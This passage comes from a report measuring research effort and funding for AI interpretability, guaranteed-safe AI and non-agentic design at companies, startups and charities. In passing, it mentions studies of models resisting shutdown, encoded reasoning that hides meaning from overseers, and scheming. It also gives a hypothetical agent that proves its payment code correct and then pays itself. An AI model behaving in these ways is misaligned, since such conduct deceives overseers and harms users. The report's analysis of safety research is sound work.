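The companies don't publish these staffing figures, and estimates based on author lists can be too high or too low. DeepMind's report lists eight authors, including Rohin Shah, whose responsibilities extend well beyond interpretability, so counting him as a full FTE overstates the total. The list also leaves out any interpretability colleagues who spent those months on another project, internal tools or unpublished work.

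Combining the author lists of several papers finds more of the missing staff but also brings in outsiders. For example, Nanda has about 50 alumni at the mentoring programme MATS, according to his profile there, *Neel Nanda*. Papers he writes with trainees carry his DeepMind affiliation, but the trainees are not DeepMind staff. Counting all his co-authors over several years would therefore give a group much larger than his team.

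### What the companies publish

A company's safety papers are easier to count than its safety researchers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They counted a paper as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They put each paper in the one category that fitted it best and used a language model to check their choices.

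| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

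These figures are old but still useful because they cover several companies using the same method. Interpretability had 19 papers and safety by design had 2. "Safety by design" also covers attempts to define agency mathematically and to build AI modelled closely on the human brain, so guaranteed-safe AI may have had two papers, one or none. The ratio of interpretability papers to guaranteed-safe AI papers must therefore have been at least 9.5 to 1.

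The boundary between interpretability and "honest AI" matters less. Delaney and colleagues put lie detectors and methods for editing a model's representation of honesty under "honest AI", although many of these count as interpretability in the wide sense. Counting all three honesty papers as interpretability would raise its share only from 24% to 28%.

A bigger problem is that companies don't publish everything, and what they hold back varies by subject. Delaney and colleagues describe interpretability research as relatively unproblematic to publish, whereas some robustness research could help attackers defeat a company's defences. Interpretability's share of the papers is therefore probably higher than its share of the work. The search rules also missed some published research. They excluded several DeepMind papers on how AI systems interact because the first author worked elsewhere, the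 company's website didn't link to them, or their titles lacked the right keywords. The rules would also have missed any verification paper whose title lacked those keywords.

Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers. The review gives the count as "12 out of the 17", which doesn't match its own total of 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which wrongly excluded some papers because of a fault in the code. Anthropic's share was 63% if it wrote 12 of the 19, or 74% if it also wrote both of the added papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the companies' interest in interpretability may be due more to Anthropic's particular history and values than to general commercial incentives.

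They nevertheless found some commercial reasons for companies to do interpretability research. Regulators may require companies to explain how their systems reach decisions, understanding a model makes it easier to improve, and impressive research attracts technical staff. They found much weaker incentives for safety by design, because it is speculative, is unlikely to improve current products and might at first produce less capable systems. They didn't expect companies to become much more interested in it.

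Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* is a newer count, but it doesn't divide safety research by subject. Finke gathered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, with the latest from 2025. He used a language model to classify each title as safety, capabilities or something else. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

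The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety mostly reflects its output around 2023, but that conclusion is too strong for the data. One reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment website, which the search hadn't covered, and Finke agreed to add it in a second version. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share, and that all three companies keep most of their work on improving language models private. Each company's safety share is therefore a fraction of only the research it chose to publish.

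### How a change of direction alters a count

DeepMind's interpretability team changed its research focus in 2025, partly by giving sparse autoencoders lower priority. Most of the available counts would show this shift as a change in the size of a field.

By the end of the year the team had adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that can stand in for that problem, and tries simple methods before complicated ones, without requiring a full explanation of how the network works. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites a case from Anthropic, where researchers were studying a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated, and simple steering of its activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes",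 which he called boring but effective. According to his MATS profile, he began to grow more pessimistic about the more ambitious kind of interpretability in the middle of 2024, well before his team announced its new approach.

If a member of the team stops training sparse autoencoders and starts building probes that detect deception, her employer, manager and salary stay the same, but how she is classified depends on who is counting.

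| Count | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's organisation count | Miscellaneous | Miscellaneous |
| Arb Research's agenda count | Sparse coding | Lie and deception detectors |
| Interpretability (wide sense) | Included | Included |
| Mechanistic interpretability only | Included | Excluded |
| Delaney and colleagues' paper count | Mechanistic interpretability | Probably honest AI |

If all eight people who wrote the sparse autoencoder report made the same move, mechanistic interpretability would have eight fewer researchers, but the total for interpretability in the wide sense would stay the same. Some of the team's work could also be classified outside interpretability. Arb Research's list of DeepMind's 2025 outputs includes a study of why models resist being shut down, by Nanda and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan. An analyst who sorts papers by subject might reasonably file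 it under misbehaviour, even though two interpretability researchers wrote it.

For this reason, a decline in mechanistic interpretability work after 2025 would be weak evidence that companies were withdrawing from studying models' internals. The wide definition is safer for comparisons over time, but it doesn't show that one of the main companies doing reverse engineering has become less confident in it.

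### Formal guarantees and non-agentic systems inside the companies

Evidence since July 2024 about work on the two design approaches is limited. Arb Research names the safety teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2025, and none is devoted to guaranteed-safe AI or non-agentic design. It also lists 14 outputs from DeepMind. Judging by their titles, five fall under interpretability in the wide sense, and none clearly belongs to either design approach.

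Some of DeepMind's work comes close to guaranteed-safe AI or non-agentic design. Its Causal Incentives Working Group uses formal models to study what an AI system has reason to do, and Delaney and colleagues cite related research from 2022 on agents that respect constraints instead of pursuing a goal as efficiently as possible. *MONA*, a 2025 paper by Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, trains an agent to optimise only over the short term, while an overseer considers longer-term effects when approving its actions. This limits the pursuit of plans over many steps, which is one of the dangerous aspects of agency. But the trained system is still an agent, and no verifier checks its outputs against a specification, so MONA belongs to neither field under this report's definitions.

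This report doesn't count filters that only judge text as non-agentic AI. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, screen conversations for attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The people who build such filters aren't trying to replace agents with a system that has no goals, and the filters mostly protect agents and chatbots that the companies intend to keep selling. Counting every such filter would make the companies the largest employers in non-agentic AI.

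The companies may still do some formal work. A few engineers proving properties of AI-written code could easily work in a product division, and so be missing from a list of safety teams.

### Computing power and AI agents

Headcounts also leave out researchers' equipment, which can be substantial for interpretability. While working on its October 2023 study of a small language model, Anthropic's team had 100 terabytes of activations for training sparse autoencoders. The team had to shuffle the data first, because an autoencoder can otherwise learn false patterns from its order. At first, every job read the whole dataset to produce its own portion of the shuffled output, which eventually took days. The engineers then switched to repeatedly splitting the data into smaller groups until each fit in one machine's memory. In May 2024 the team applied sparse autoencoders to a model several orders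 of magnitude larger and found tens of millions of features, Anthropic's term for the patterns the autoencoders identify.

Eighteen people with that infrastructure can run experiments that a team of the same size at most universities can't, although Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability methods without using the largest models. Someone training autoencoders on a commercial model also needs far more computing than a mathematician writing a safety specification, so comparing FTEs probably understates how much the companies put into interpretability.

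Promises of computing power aren't a reliable measure of how much companies invest in safety research either. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, meant to work out how to control AI more capable than people. The team disbanded within a year, and Fortune (2024) reported that it had never received the promised share.

Headcounts also omit AI agents, so they understate how much a research team gets done when a model writes code or runs experiments for it. By 2025 DeepMind had a safety team for automated alignment research, according to Arb Research.

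As an invented example, suppose that agents did a quarter of an interpretability team's work and people did the rest at their usual pace. The team would do 1/0.75, or about 1.33, times as much work as the same number of people without agents. The real multiplier could be smaller, because people spend time supervising agents, or larger, because agents presumably also speed up some of the work that people lead.

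AI agents may not help the three fields equally. They can write and run the code that makes up most of an interpretability experiment, but someone still has to judge whether an agent's explanation of a circuit is right. A proof is easier to trust because a small program can check it, no matter what produced it. Guaranteed-safe AI might therefore gain more from each agent than interpretability does, at least in the search for proofs. People would still have to check whether the world model is accurate.

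## Should investment in interpretability and formal verification companies be counted?

Outside the large AI companies, investors have put about $215 million into startups that sell interpretability tools and about $516 million into startups that use AI to write machine-checked proofs or verified code. Counting all of it would make guaranteed-safe AI look better funded than interpretability, even though interpretability has more researchers. Most of the verification money probably shouldn't count, because the companies that raised it aren't trying to contain advanced AI. The interpretability money should count, but only after adjusting for the share spent on sales and the number of years it has to last.

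### Goodfire

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in June 2024, raised 96% of the interpretability money.

| Date | Round | Sum | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7M | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50M | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150M | B Capital |
| **Total** | | **$207M** | |

Goodfire announced each of its funding rounds itself. Deng (2024) said the $7 million seed round would pay for a larger engineering and research team and for work on the company's core technology (*Goodfire raises $7M seed*). Goodfire said the $50 million Series A was for research and for developing a product called Ember (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). The $150 million Series B valued the company at $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*), and its new investors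 included Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt (Venture Capital Access Online, *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*, 2026). Bloomberg's Torrence put the total at $209 million (*AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*), but the $2 million difference from the sum of the three rounds is too small to matter here.

Goodfire clearly states a safety purpose. It is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. According to its job advertisement *Research Scientist*, its goal is to understand and align AI "so humanity can trust superintelligence".

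Goodfire also sells products. To build one of them, Ember, it recorded the activations of a publicly available language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained sparse autoencoders on them. A customer can search the resulting features for one that corresponds to, say, sarcasm, then use it to sort messages or turn it down to change how the model writes. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, found that Goodfire charged between $0.35 and $1.90 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), depending on the model's size. Goodfire now offers a broader platform, mainly for designing and monitoring models and for scientific discovery. In one project, it used interpretability during training to halve a language model's rate of false statements. In another, it examined a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found what it describes as a new class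 of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

Staff estimates have risen along with the money, but they count different groups of people. McAleese's September 2025 estimate of 29 FTEs was meant to count people working on technical safety. The job-listing site TrueUp gave 40 employees in June 2026, and Fast AI Jobs' *Compute Lead* listed the company as having 51–200 late that year. Both job sites count all employees, so some of the apparent growth may be in sales and administration.

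OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but the companies didn't reach a deal, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

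A $5 billion purchase would have added little or nothing to research spending by itself, because the buyer's money goes to the company's shareholders. The $1.25 billion valuation isn't a research budget either, because it is the value of all the company's shares at the price the latest investors paid, and those investors put in only $150 million.

In November 2026 the two companies agreed to a smaller arrangement, under which Goodfire is to send interpretability researchers to work inside OpenAI and watch for unintended behaviour while models train. This is plainly interpretability work for safety, but a researcher paid by Goodfire and working at OpenAI could be counted in both companies' totals. IT之家 also relays that Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another startup. Anyone who adds Anthropic's spending on interpretability to Goodfire's funding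 should count that $1 million only once.

### Smaller interpretability companies

The other companies are much smaller. Tilde, founded in 2024, has raised $8 million from Khosla Ventures, according to Contrary Research, and McAleese listed it as having 5 FTEs. It uses interpretability to improve models, for example at solving problems or generating video, and has moved towards infrastructure that makes interpretability tools cheaper to train. Its aims are more commercial than safety-related, although cheaper tools would also help safety researchers.

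Wisent, founded in 2025, had raised between £250,000 and £500,000 from Entrepreneur First and Transpose by August of that year. It sells guardrails that inspect a model's activations and change its behaviour. This is closer to safety work, but the guardrails use quick filters trained on small datasets and don't require anyone to trace a circuit. Wisent therefore counts as interpretability only in the broad sense.

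The $215 million excludes Guide Labs, which had 4 FTEs in McAleese's table, and Reticular, which interprets protein models. Only a very large funding round at one of them would change the overall result, since Goodfire has raised about 26 times as much as Tilde.

### Companies that sell machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof as code in a language called Lean, and a program called a proof assistant checks it line by line. Engineers use the same idea to confirm that software or a chip meets its specification. This work used to be slow and require experts, but several startups are now training AI systems to do it.

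| Company | Rounds | Raised | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic | September 2024, July 2025, November 2025 | $295M | Mathematical reasoning without errors; verified software and chips |
| Axiom | March 2026 | $200M | A verified foundation for AI agents that write software and do science |
| Lanyon AI | August 2026 | $10.6M | Provably correct code for science and engineering |
| Midas | One, closed before its public launch | $10M | Making AI systems reliable and secure |
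| **Total** | | **$515.6M** | |

Harmonic has raised the most. SVDaily's *Harmonic Raises $120 Million Series C* (2025) lists its three rounds: $75 million led by Sequoia Capital, $100 million led by Kleiner Perkins, and $120 million led by Ribbit Capital. Harmonic's model, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and proves its answers in Lean. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, named blockchain, finance and aerospace as markets for verified software in SVDaily's *Harmonic Lands $100 Million Series B* (2025). By October 2026, Aristotle could check software in C and chip designs in Verilog, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. Harmonic wants its own AI to be accurate and its customers' software to work, which are different goals from keeping an advanced AI from doing harm.

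Axiom raised its $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion from a group led by Menlo Ventures, which also led Goodfire's Series A. Axiom's largest published achievement is in pure mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that its agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into roughly 16 million lines of checked code.

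Lanyon AI (2026) sells to aerospace and nuclear engineers. Its investors, led by Dimension, are funding simulations that engineers can trust, and the company doesn't present itself as a safety project either.

Midas, by contrast, says it is building a barrier between AI outputs and real-world systems, so that results are "proven before they are allowed through". This is very close to a gatekeeper, but a gatekeeper also needs a world model, and Midas promises only to verify "outputs, data, and reasoning". Its first markets include biotechnology, defence and finance, so it may end up selling verified software like the others, despite its more ambitious description.

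Staff figures for these companies are scarce. Harmonic's funding announcements include none, and Midas says only that 11 medallists from international mathematics and informatics olympiads formed it. The $516 million is a minimum because it leaves out other firms in the same business, such as Theorem.

### From a funding round to a year's research

In a funding round, investors give a company money in return for shares. The money resembles a general-support grant because the company can spend it on anything, and it has to last until the company earns enough to cover its expenses or raises more.

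Treating a funding round as spending can be badly misleading. Harmonic, for example, raised $100 million in July 2025 and another $120 million four months later. To use up the first round in that time, it would have had to spend at a rate of $300 million a year. It is much more likely that most of the July money was still in the bank.

A company also has to sell its products. TrueUp listed 23 vacancies at Goodfire, of which 13 (57%) were outside research: six in marketing, three in sales, two in business operations and two in human resources. This doesn't mean that 57% of Goodfire's staff work outside research, since a firm that began with researchers will naturally advertise for salespeople later. But some of these jobs pay almost as much as research. Goodfire offers $200,000–375,000 a year for a *Demand Generation Lead*, who would find customers, and $200,000–400,000 for research scientists.

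Suppose Goodfire spends its $150 million Series B evenly over three years and half of the spending goes to research. The company has published neither figure.

$150 million ÷ 3 years × 0.5 = $25 million a year

The result is a sixth of the headline sum, and it moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Spent over | 30% on research | 50% on research | 70% on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $22.5M | $37.5M | $52.5M |
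| 3 years | $15M | $25M | $35M |
| 4 years | $11.3M | $18.8M | $26.3M |

The highest estimate is nearly five times the lowest. Staff numbers provide a rough check on the middle estimate of $25 million a year. If half of Goodfire's 40 employees in June 2026 were researchers, that would be $1.25 million per researcher, or three to six times the advertised salary. Computing could account for some of the difference, since Goodfire has recorded activations from a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Still, this suggests that Goodfire was spending less than $25 million a year on research then and would reach that rate only after hiring more people. Dividing a funding round evenly across years probably overstates spending in the first year and understates it in the last.

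Goodfire was also still spending money from its earlier rounds. Treated the same way, the seed round and Series A add $9.5 million a year while they last, for a total of $34.5 million. The true figure could be higher if Goodfire also spends income from customers on research.

Even $34.5 million a year includes work that has little to do with AI safety, such as interpretability research to find biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. If half of Goodfire's research were of this kind, its safety research would cost about $17 million a year.

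### Does verified code count as guaranteed-safe AI?

The case for counting the proof companies is that their tools could help provide the steady supply of proofs a gatekeeper needs. Nobody will run a power grid with a gatekeeper if each proof takes an expert several weeks. Harmonic and Axiom are reducing the expert time each proof takes, and a team building a gatekeeper could buy their tools instead of developing its own.

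A world model detailed enough to be useful would also have to keep a great many interdependent definitions and assumptions consistent. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a verifier working from two contradictory assumptions could certify a dangerous command as safe. Axiom faced a similar problem when it translated the Stacks Project. The company's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that the definitions mustn't "fight with each other", and Axiom wasn't sure at first that its agents could keep 16 million lines connected.

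People who work on guaranteed-safe AI have themselves moved towards software verification. Dalrymple and colleagues include verified translation from C to Rust among their examples, and ARIA's programme has shifted towards verified software. It would be inconsistent to count a project if ARIA funds it but not if a venture capital firm such as Sequoia does.

However, a proof covers only what its statement covers. A theorem in algebraic geometry has no bearing on what an AI system will do. A proof about software can guarantee how the software behaves, but not how the AI that wrote it behaves. For example, an AI agent could write a payment program, prove that every payment goes to the account entered and that no payment goes out twice, and then enter its own account number. The proof would still be valid. Preventing the theft would have required a specification for the agent's actions and a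 model of whose money it was.

The same gap appears in fusion control software. CNA reports that DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, said Aristotle rebuilt some of the software that controls its reactor in four hours, from a single paper and a 254-word prompt. Proving that such software matches its specification would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the reactor stays within safe limits unless the specification included an accurate model of the plasma.

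Jonathan Gorard, the head of Lanyon AI, warns of a further problem he calls misformalization. When a language model writes a program and then writes a proof in Lean, the proof may describe a slightly different program. To avoid this, Lanyon has the language model write only a specification, from which conventional software generates the code and the proof together. The company claims that the code will then always match the specification.

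That may well fix the mismatch between code and proof, but the specification can still be wrong. If it requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Under Lanyon's method, a language model writes the specification, so the least predictable component handles the step where reliability matters most.

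For counting money, the case against inclusion is stronger. Proof tools are an input to guaranteed-safe AI, much as computer chips are an input to interpretability, and nobody adds Nvidia's revenue to the interpretability total. Investors are backing Harmonic and Axiom because they expect the companies to sell checked mathematics and software, and they would presumably do so even if nobody had proposed a gatekeeper. The argument about ARIA and Sequoia is good, but it equally supports leaving out some of ARIA's projects.

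The companies should still be listed on a separate line, because if their tools make proofs cheap, a small guaranteed-safe field could achieve much more than its budget would otherwise allow. A company should count toward the field's total only if it says it is trying to constrain AI systems. Of these four, only Midas qualifies, with some doubt.

### How the choice changes the total

The table shows what the four companies would add to guaranteed-safe AI under different rules. As in the Goodfire example, each round is spread over three years and half of the money is assumed to go to research. The rule that includes code but excludes mathematics counts a quarter of Harmonic's and Axiom's work as code. This share is an assumption, because neither company has published one.

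| What counts as guaranteed-safe AI | Companies included | Raised | Research per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company that sells proofs or verified code | None | $0 | $0 |
| Companies that aim to secure AI systems | Midas | $10M | $1.7M |
| Verified code, but not mathematics | Midas, Lanyon AI, a quarter of Harmonic and Axiom | $144M | $24M |
| All AI-written proofs and verified code | All four | $516M | $86M |

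Goodfire and Tilde have together raised $215 million, or about $36 million a year. Interpretability companies have therefore raised about 22 times as much as guaranteed-safe companies if only Midas counts, but less than half as much if all four do. That choice changes the guaranteed-safe figure by a factor of more than 50. Uncertainty about Goodfire's spending has much less effect, since changing both assumptions in the Goodfire example changed the answer by a factor of five.

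Headcounts are just as sensitive to this choice. Arb Research's range for guaranteed-safe AI starts at 10 FTEs, so counting Midas would roughly double the low estimate for the field if the company's 11 medallists all work there full-time.

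## How much have charitable funders given to each field?

Charities pay for much of the safety research done outside companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It investigates possible grants and recommends them to donors, mainly Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people for the field and supporting its institutions). That sum covers many kinds of work, so finding how much went to interpretability requires going through individual grants.

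Little of the money can easily be assigned to a field. In a sample of 41 AI grants worth $85.6 million, apparently all from the first half of 2025, one grant of $1.6 million (about 2% of the total) went to an interpretability organisation. None clearly went to guaranteed-safe AI or non-agentic design. The 2% figure is not a reliable estimate of interpretability's share of charitable money, because 44% of the sample was general support, which recipients can spend as they like.

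### Coding a grants database

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the title, recipient, topic, award date and amount of 2,289 grants across all its causes, and anyone can download it as a spreadsheet. To sort the grants by field, an analyst has to choose which years to cover, read each description and assign each grant a field. Several of the choices made in this process affect the result.

Filtering the database by topic misses some large AI grants. The 20 grants on its first page all date from June 2025, and 16 of them concern AI. Good Ventures files three of the 16 under "Global Catastrophic Risks" instead of "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Those three include the largest grant on the page and account for 48% of the page's AI money.

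Some grant descriptions are detailed enough to assign to a field. Open Philanthropy recommended $737,000 over two years for a group led by Atticus Geiger to do interpretability research, write course materials on mechanistic interpretability and run a mentoring programme. All of that counts as interpretability, although some of it is teaching. Other descriptions are too short to code. Open Philanthropy also recommended $2 million over two years to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for "research on AI safety". Nothing in that description supports coding the grant as non-agentic design, even though Yoshua Bengio founded Mila. Open Philanthropy also lists $2.6 million for computing for AI safety research at the University of California, Berkeley, which doesn't identify a field either, so both grants are best coded as "unassigned".

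A grant that lasts several years can be counted in full in the year of the award or spread evenly over its term. Geiger's two-year grant is $737,000 by the first method and $368,500 a year by the second. The first method measures how much the funder awarded in a given year. The second is closer to what the researchers had available to spend, so it is better for comparing funding with FTEs.

The database also changes after publication. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $1,843,463 to a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Longterm Wiki's copy of the entry, *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)*, describes two grants totalling $2,123,463. Someone probably added a second grant of $280,000 to the existing entry, raising its total by 15%. Analysts who download the database a few months apart could therefore get different totals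 for the same month, and counting entries can understate the number of grants.

Grants for general support are the hardest to assign to a field. An analyst can leave them out, count them only in the overall total, or divide them among fields using outside information about what the recipient does. All three methods are defensible, but they can produce very different results.

### Forty-one grants

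The 16 AI grants of June 2025 add up to $56.0 million. Sorted by their titles, they fall into these groups:

| Purpose | Grants | Sum | Share | Share without BlueDot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and careers | 5 | $27.25M | 49% | 5% |
| Technical research and tools | 8 | $17.63M | 31% | 58% |
| Governance and policy | 3 | $11.14M | 20% | 37% |
| **Total** | **16** | **$56.02M** | **100%** | **100%** |

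The last column leaves out one grant, $25.6 million in general support for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Including that grant would make it look as if the funder spent mostly on training that month, but most of the other money went to technical work.

None of the 16 titles mentions interpretability, formal guarantees or non-agentic AI. The largest technical grant, $10.9 million to the nonprofit OpenMined, is for secure enclaves, protected computing environments where outsiders can test a language model. Others are for benchmarks or for studies of how models misbehave. One of them, $396,000 for research on emergent misalignment at an organisation called Meridian, might fund interpretability work, since some researchers study that problem with model diffing.

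A month is a short period, so a second list helps. Open Philanthropy's page for its AI focus area showed 25 grants without dates, although several titles mention 2025. The page gives no amount for one of them, a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity theory, but Open Philanthropy lists it elsewhere as $1,650,000. With that amount included, the grants total $29.6 million. Counting the blank as zero would understate the total by 6%.

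This list has one interpretability grant, $1,557,000 for the operating expenses of Timaeus. "Operating expenses" doesn't identify a field, so the classification relies on McAleese's table, which puts Timaeus under interpretability. He estimated its staff at 8 FTEs. If the grant covered one year and Timaeus had no other income, that would be about $195,000 per FTE, far below the $1.25 million per researcher implied by the middle estimate for Goodfire. A dollar given to a small nonprofit may pay for several times as much research time as a dollar invested in a startup, though the startup's researchers probably have more computing power.

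### Dividing up one general-support grant

The two lists combined contain 41 grants worth $85.6 million. BlueDot's grant is 30% of that money, so the split between fields depends heavily on how it is counted. The last row of the next table divides it using McAleese's headcount, in which interpretability has 122 of the 604 active FTEs and guaranteed-safe AI has 1. The other general-support grants, mostly to policy and forecasting groups, stay unassigned throughout.

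| Treatment of BlueDot's grant | Interpretability | Share of total | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the sample | $1.56M | 2.6% | $0 |
| Kept in the total, unassigned | $1.56M | 1.8% | $0 |
| Divided by headcount | $6.74M | 7.9% | $0.04M |

Dividing the grant by headcount more than quadruples the interpretability figure and produces a ratio of about 159 to 1 between interpretability and guaranteed-safe AI. All of the guaranteed-safe figure and most of the interpretability figure come from McAleese's headcount, so the ratio isn't a finding about money, and citing it as evidence that the headcount is right would be circular.

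The safest choice for a published figure is to keep general support in the total as unassigned, as long as the unassigned amount appears next to it. There is a reasonable case for dividing general support among the fields, because some of BlueDot's students will presumably become interpretability researchers, and leaving the grant out ignores the cost of training them. But no one knows in advance what the students will work on, and some will go into policy.

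### The 2025 request for proposals

Funders also show their priorities when they invite applications. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy said it expected to spend roughly $40 million on technical AI safety over five months, and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in five clusters, marked its favourites and warned that three areas would face a high bar.

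| Cluster | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **21** | **8** | **3** |

Model transparency is the interpretability cluster, and it has more areas than any other cluster. Its seven areas are practical applications of white-box techniques (those that use a model's internals), monitoring of activations, finding features, toy models, interpretability benchmarks, training models to reason in words, and new architectures that are easier to understand. The first five fit the wide definition of interpretability. Training a model to write out its reasoning doesn't require examining its internals, and new architectures are the borderline case of models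 that are interpretable by design.

Interpretability therefore had between a quarter and a third of the areas, but the number of areas is a poor guide to the money. Open Philanthropy was keenest on adversarial work, in which one team tries to make a model misbehave and another tries to prevent it. The only interpretability area it favoured was practical applications, and it noted that researchers had found few cases where interpretability methods beat methods that ignore a model's internals. In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy (2025) required projects in that area to compare their results with the best of those methods. It also wanted work on features to look beyond sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's team took a similar direction later that year.

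No area was devoted to guaranteed-safe AI. The cluster called "trust from first principles" sounds similar, and Open Philanthropy compares its aim to the way engineers come to trust nuclear power plants and orbital rockets. Its two areas are estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's activations, which is partly interpretability, and theory about what networks tend to learn. Neither involves a verifier that checks outputs against a specification.

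Formal proofs appear in the guide under toy models. Open Philanthropy invited researchers to reverse-engineer very small networks and use them to test a proposed link between how well people understand a network and how long a formal proof about its behaviour must be. A grant for this work would still count as interpretability, because the proofs would be about the network itself and would not use a world model.

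A team proposing a gatekeeper or a non-agentic AI would probably have had to apply under "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", one of the areas with a high bar. Applicants had to explain how their plan would deal with scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Scientist AI's designers could answer that they want a system with no goals to hide. But Open Philanthropy also preferred plans with some chance of matching the computing efficiency of current language models, which is harder to promise for a system trained from scratch. It offered planning grants of three to six months for ideas not yet ready for full funding.

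Open Philanthropy's request for proposals is good evidence of where money was likely to go, but its high bar for these approaches is only weak evidence that they are unpromising. Open Philanthropy did write that moonshots had "failed to make clear progress", but it also said that it might lack the expertise to tell which proposals were useful, and that the whole list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew. A funder with several interpretability specialists and nobody who works on verification would produce much the same list whatever the merits of the two fields.

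The amount awarded in each area is harder to establish because the grants database has no column linking grants to the request for proposals. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, although the form stayed open until 15 July for revised and late submissions, according to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025). Some grants from June 2025 have titles that closely match the request's areas. Good Ventures lists $244,614 to Meridian and $218,000 to the University of Maryland for work on encoded reasoning, where a model's written reasoning carries hidden meaning. This was one of Open Philanthropy's favourite areas, so both grants probably came from the request. Together they make up about 1% of the announced $40 million. That sum is planned spending, so it shouldn't be included in any field's total unless someone can match it to awards.

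### From $168 million to $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown so fast that a breakdown by field from early 2025 may already be out of date. It reports committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding combined in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

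Some of these commitments cover more than one year. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and other training projects, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. In the June 2025 sample, it received $195,000. The new commitment is larger than the total announced for the 2025 request for proposals, and it belongs to none of the three fields. If several commitments of this size went to training in 2026, total giving could triple while direct support for interpretability stayed flat.

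Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. AI safety, security and fieldbuilding therefore made up at most about 35% of its giving. Coefficient Giving also reports that it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. An analyst who classifies only the grants in the Good Ventures database will miss a growing part of the total.

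Earlier totals are probably not comparable with recent ones. An overview on the discussion site LessWrong, quoted by Longterm Wiki and using data to 2024, found that Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 12% of its $2.8 billion in donations. This is hard to reconcile with the organisation's own figure for 2024. If both were right and measured the same thing, half of its AI safety giving over those eight years would have come in 2024 alone. The overview probably used a narrower definition, perhaps leaving out fieldbuilding grants filed under another topic, as the BlueDot grant was in June 2025. Dividing $351 million by an older figure of this kind would exaggerate the growth.

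### Other charitable funders

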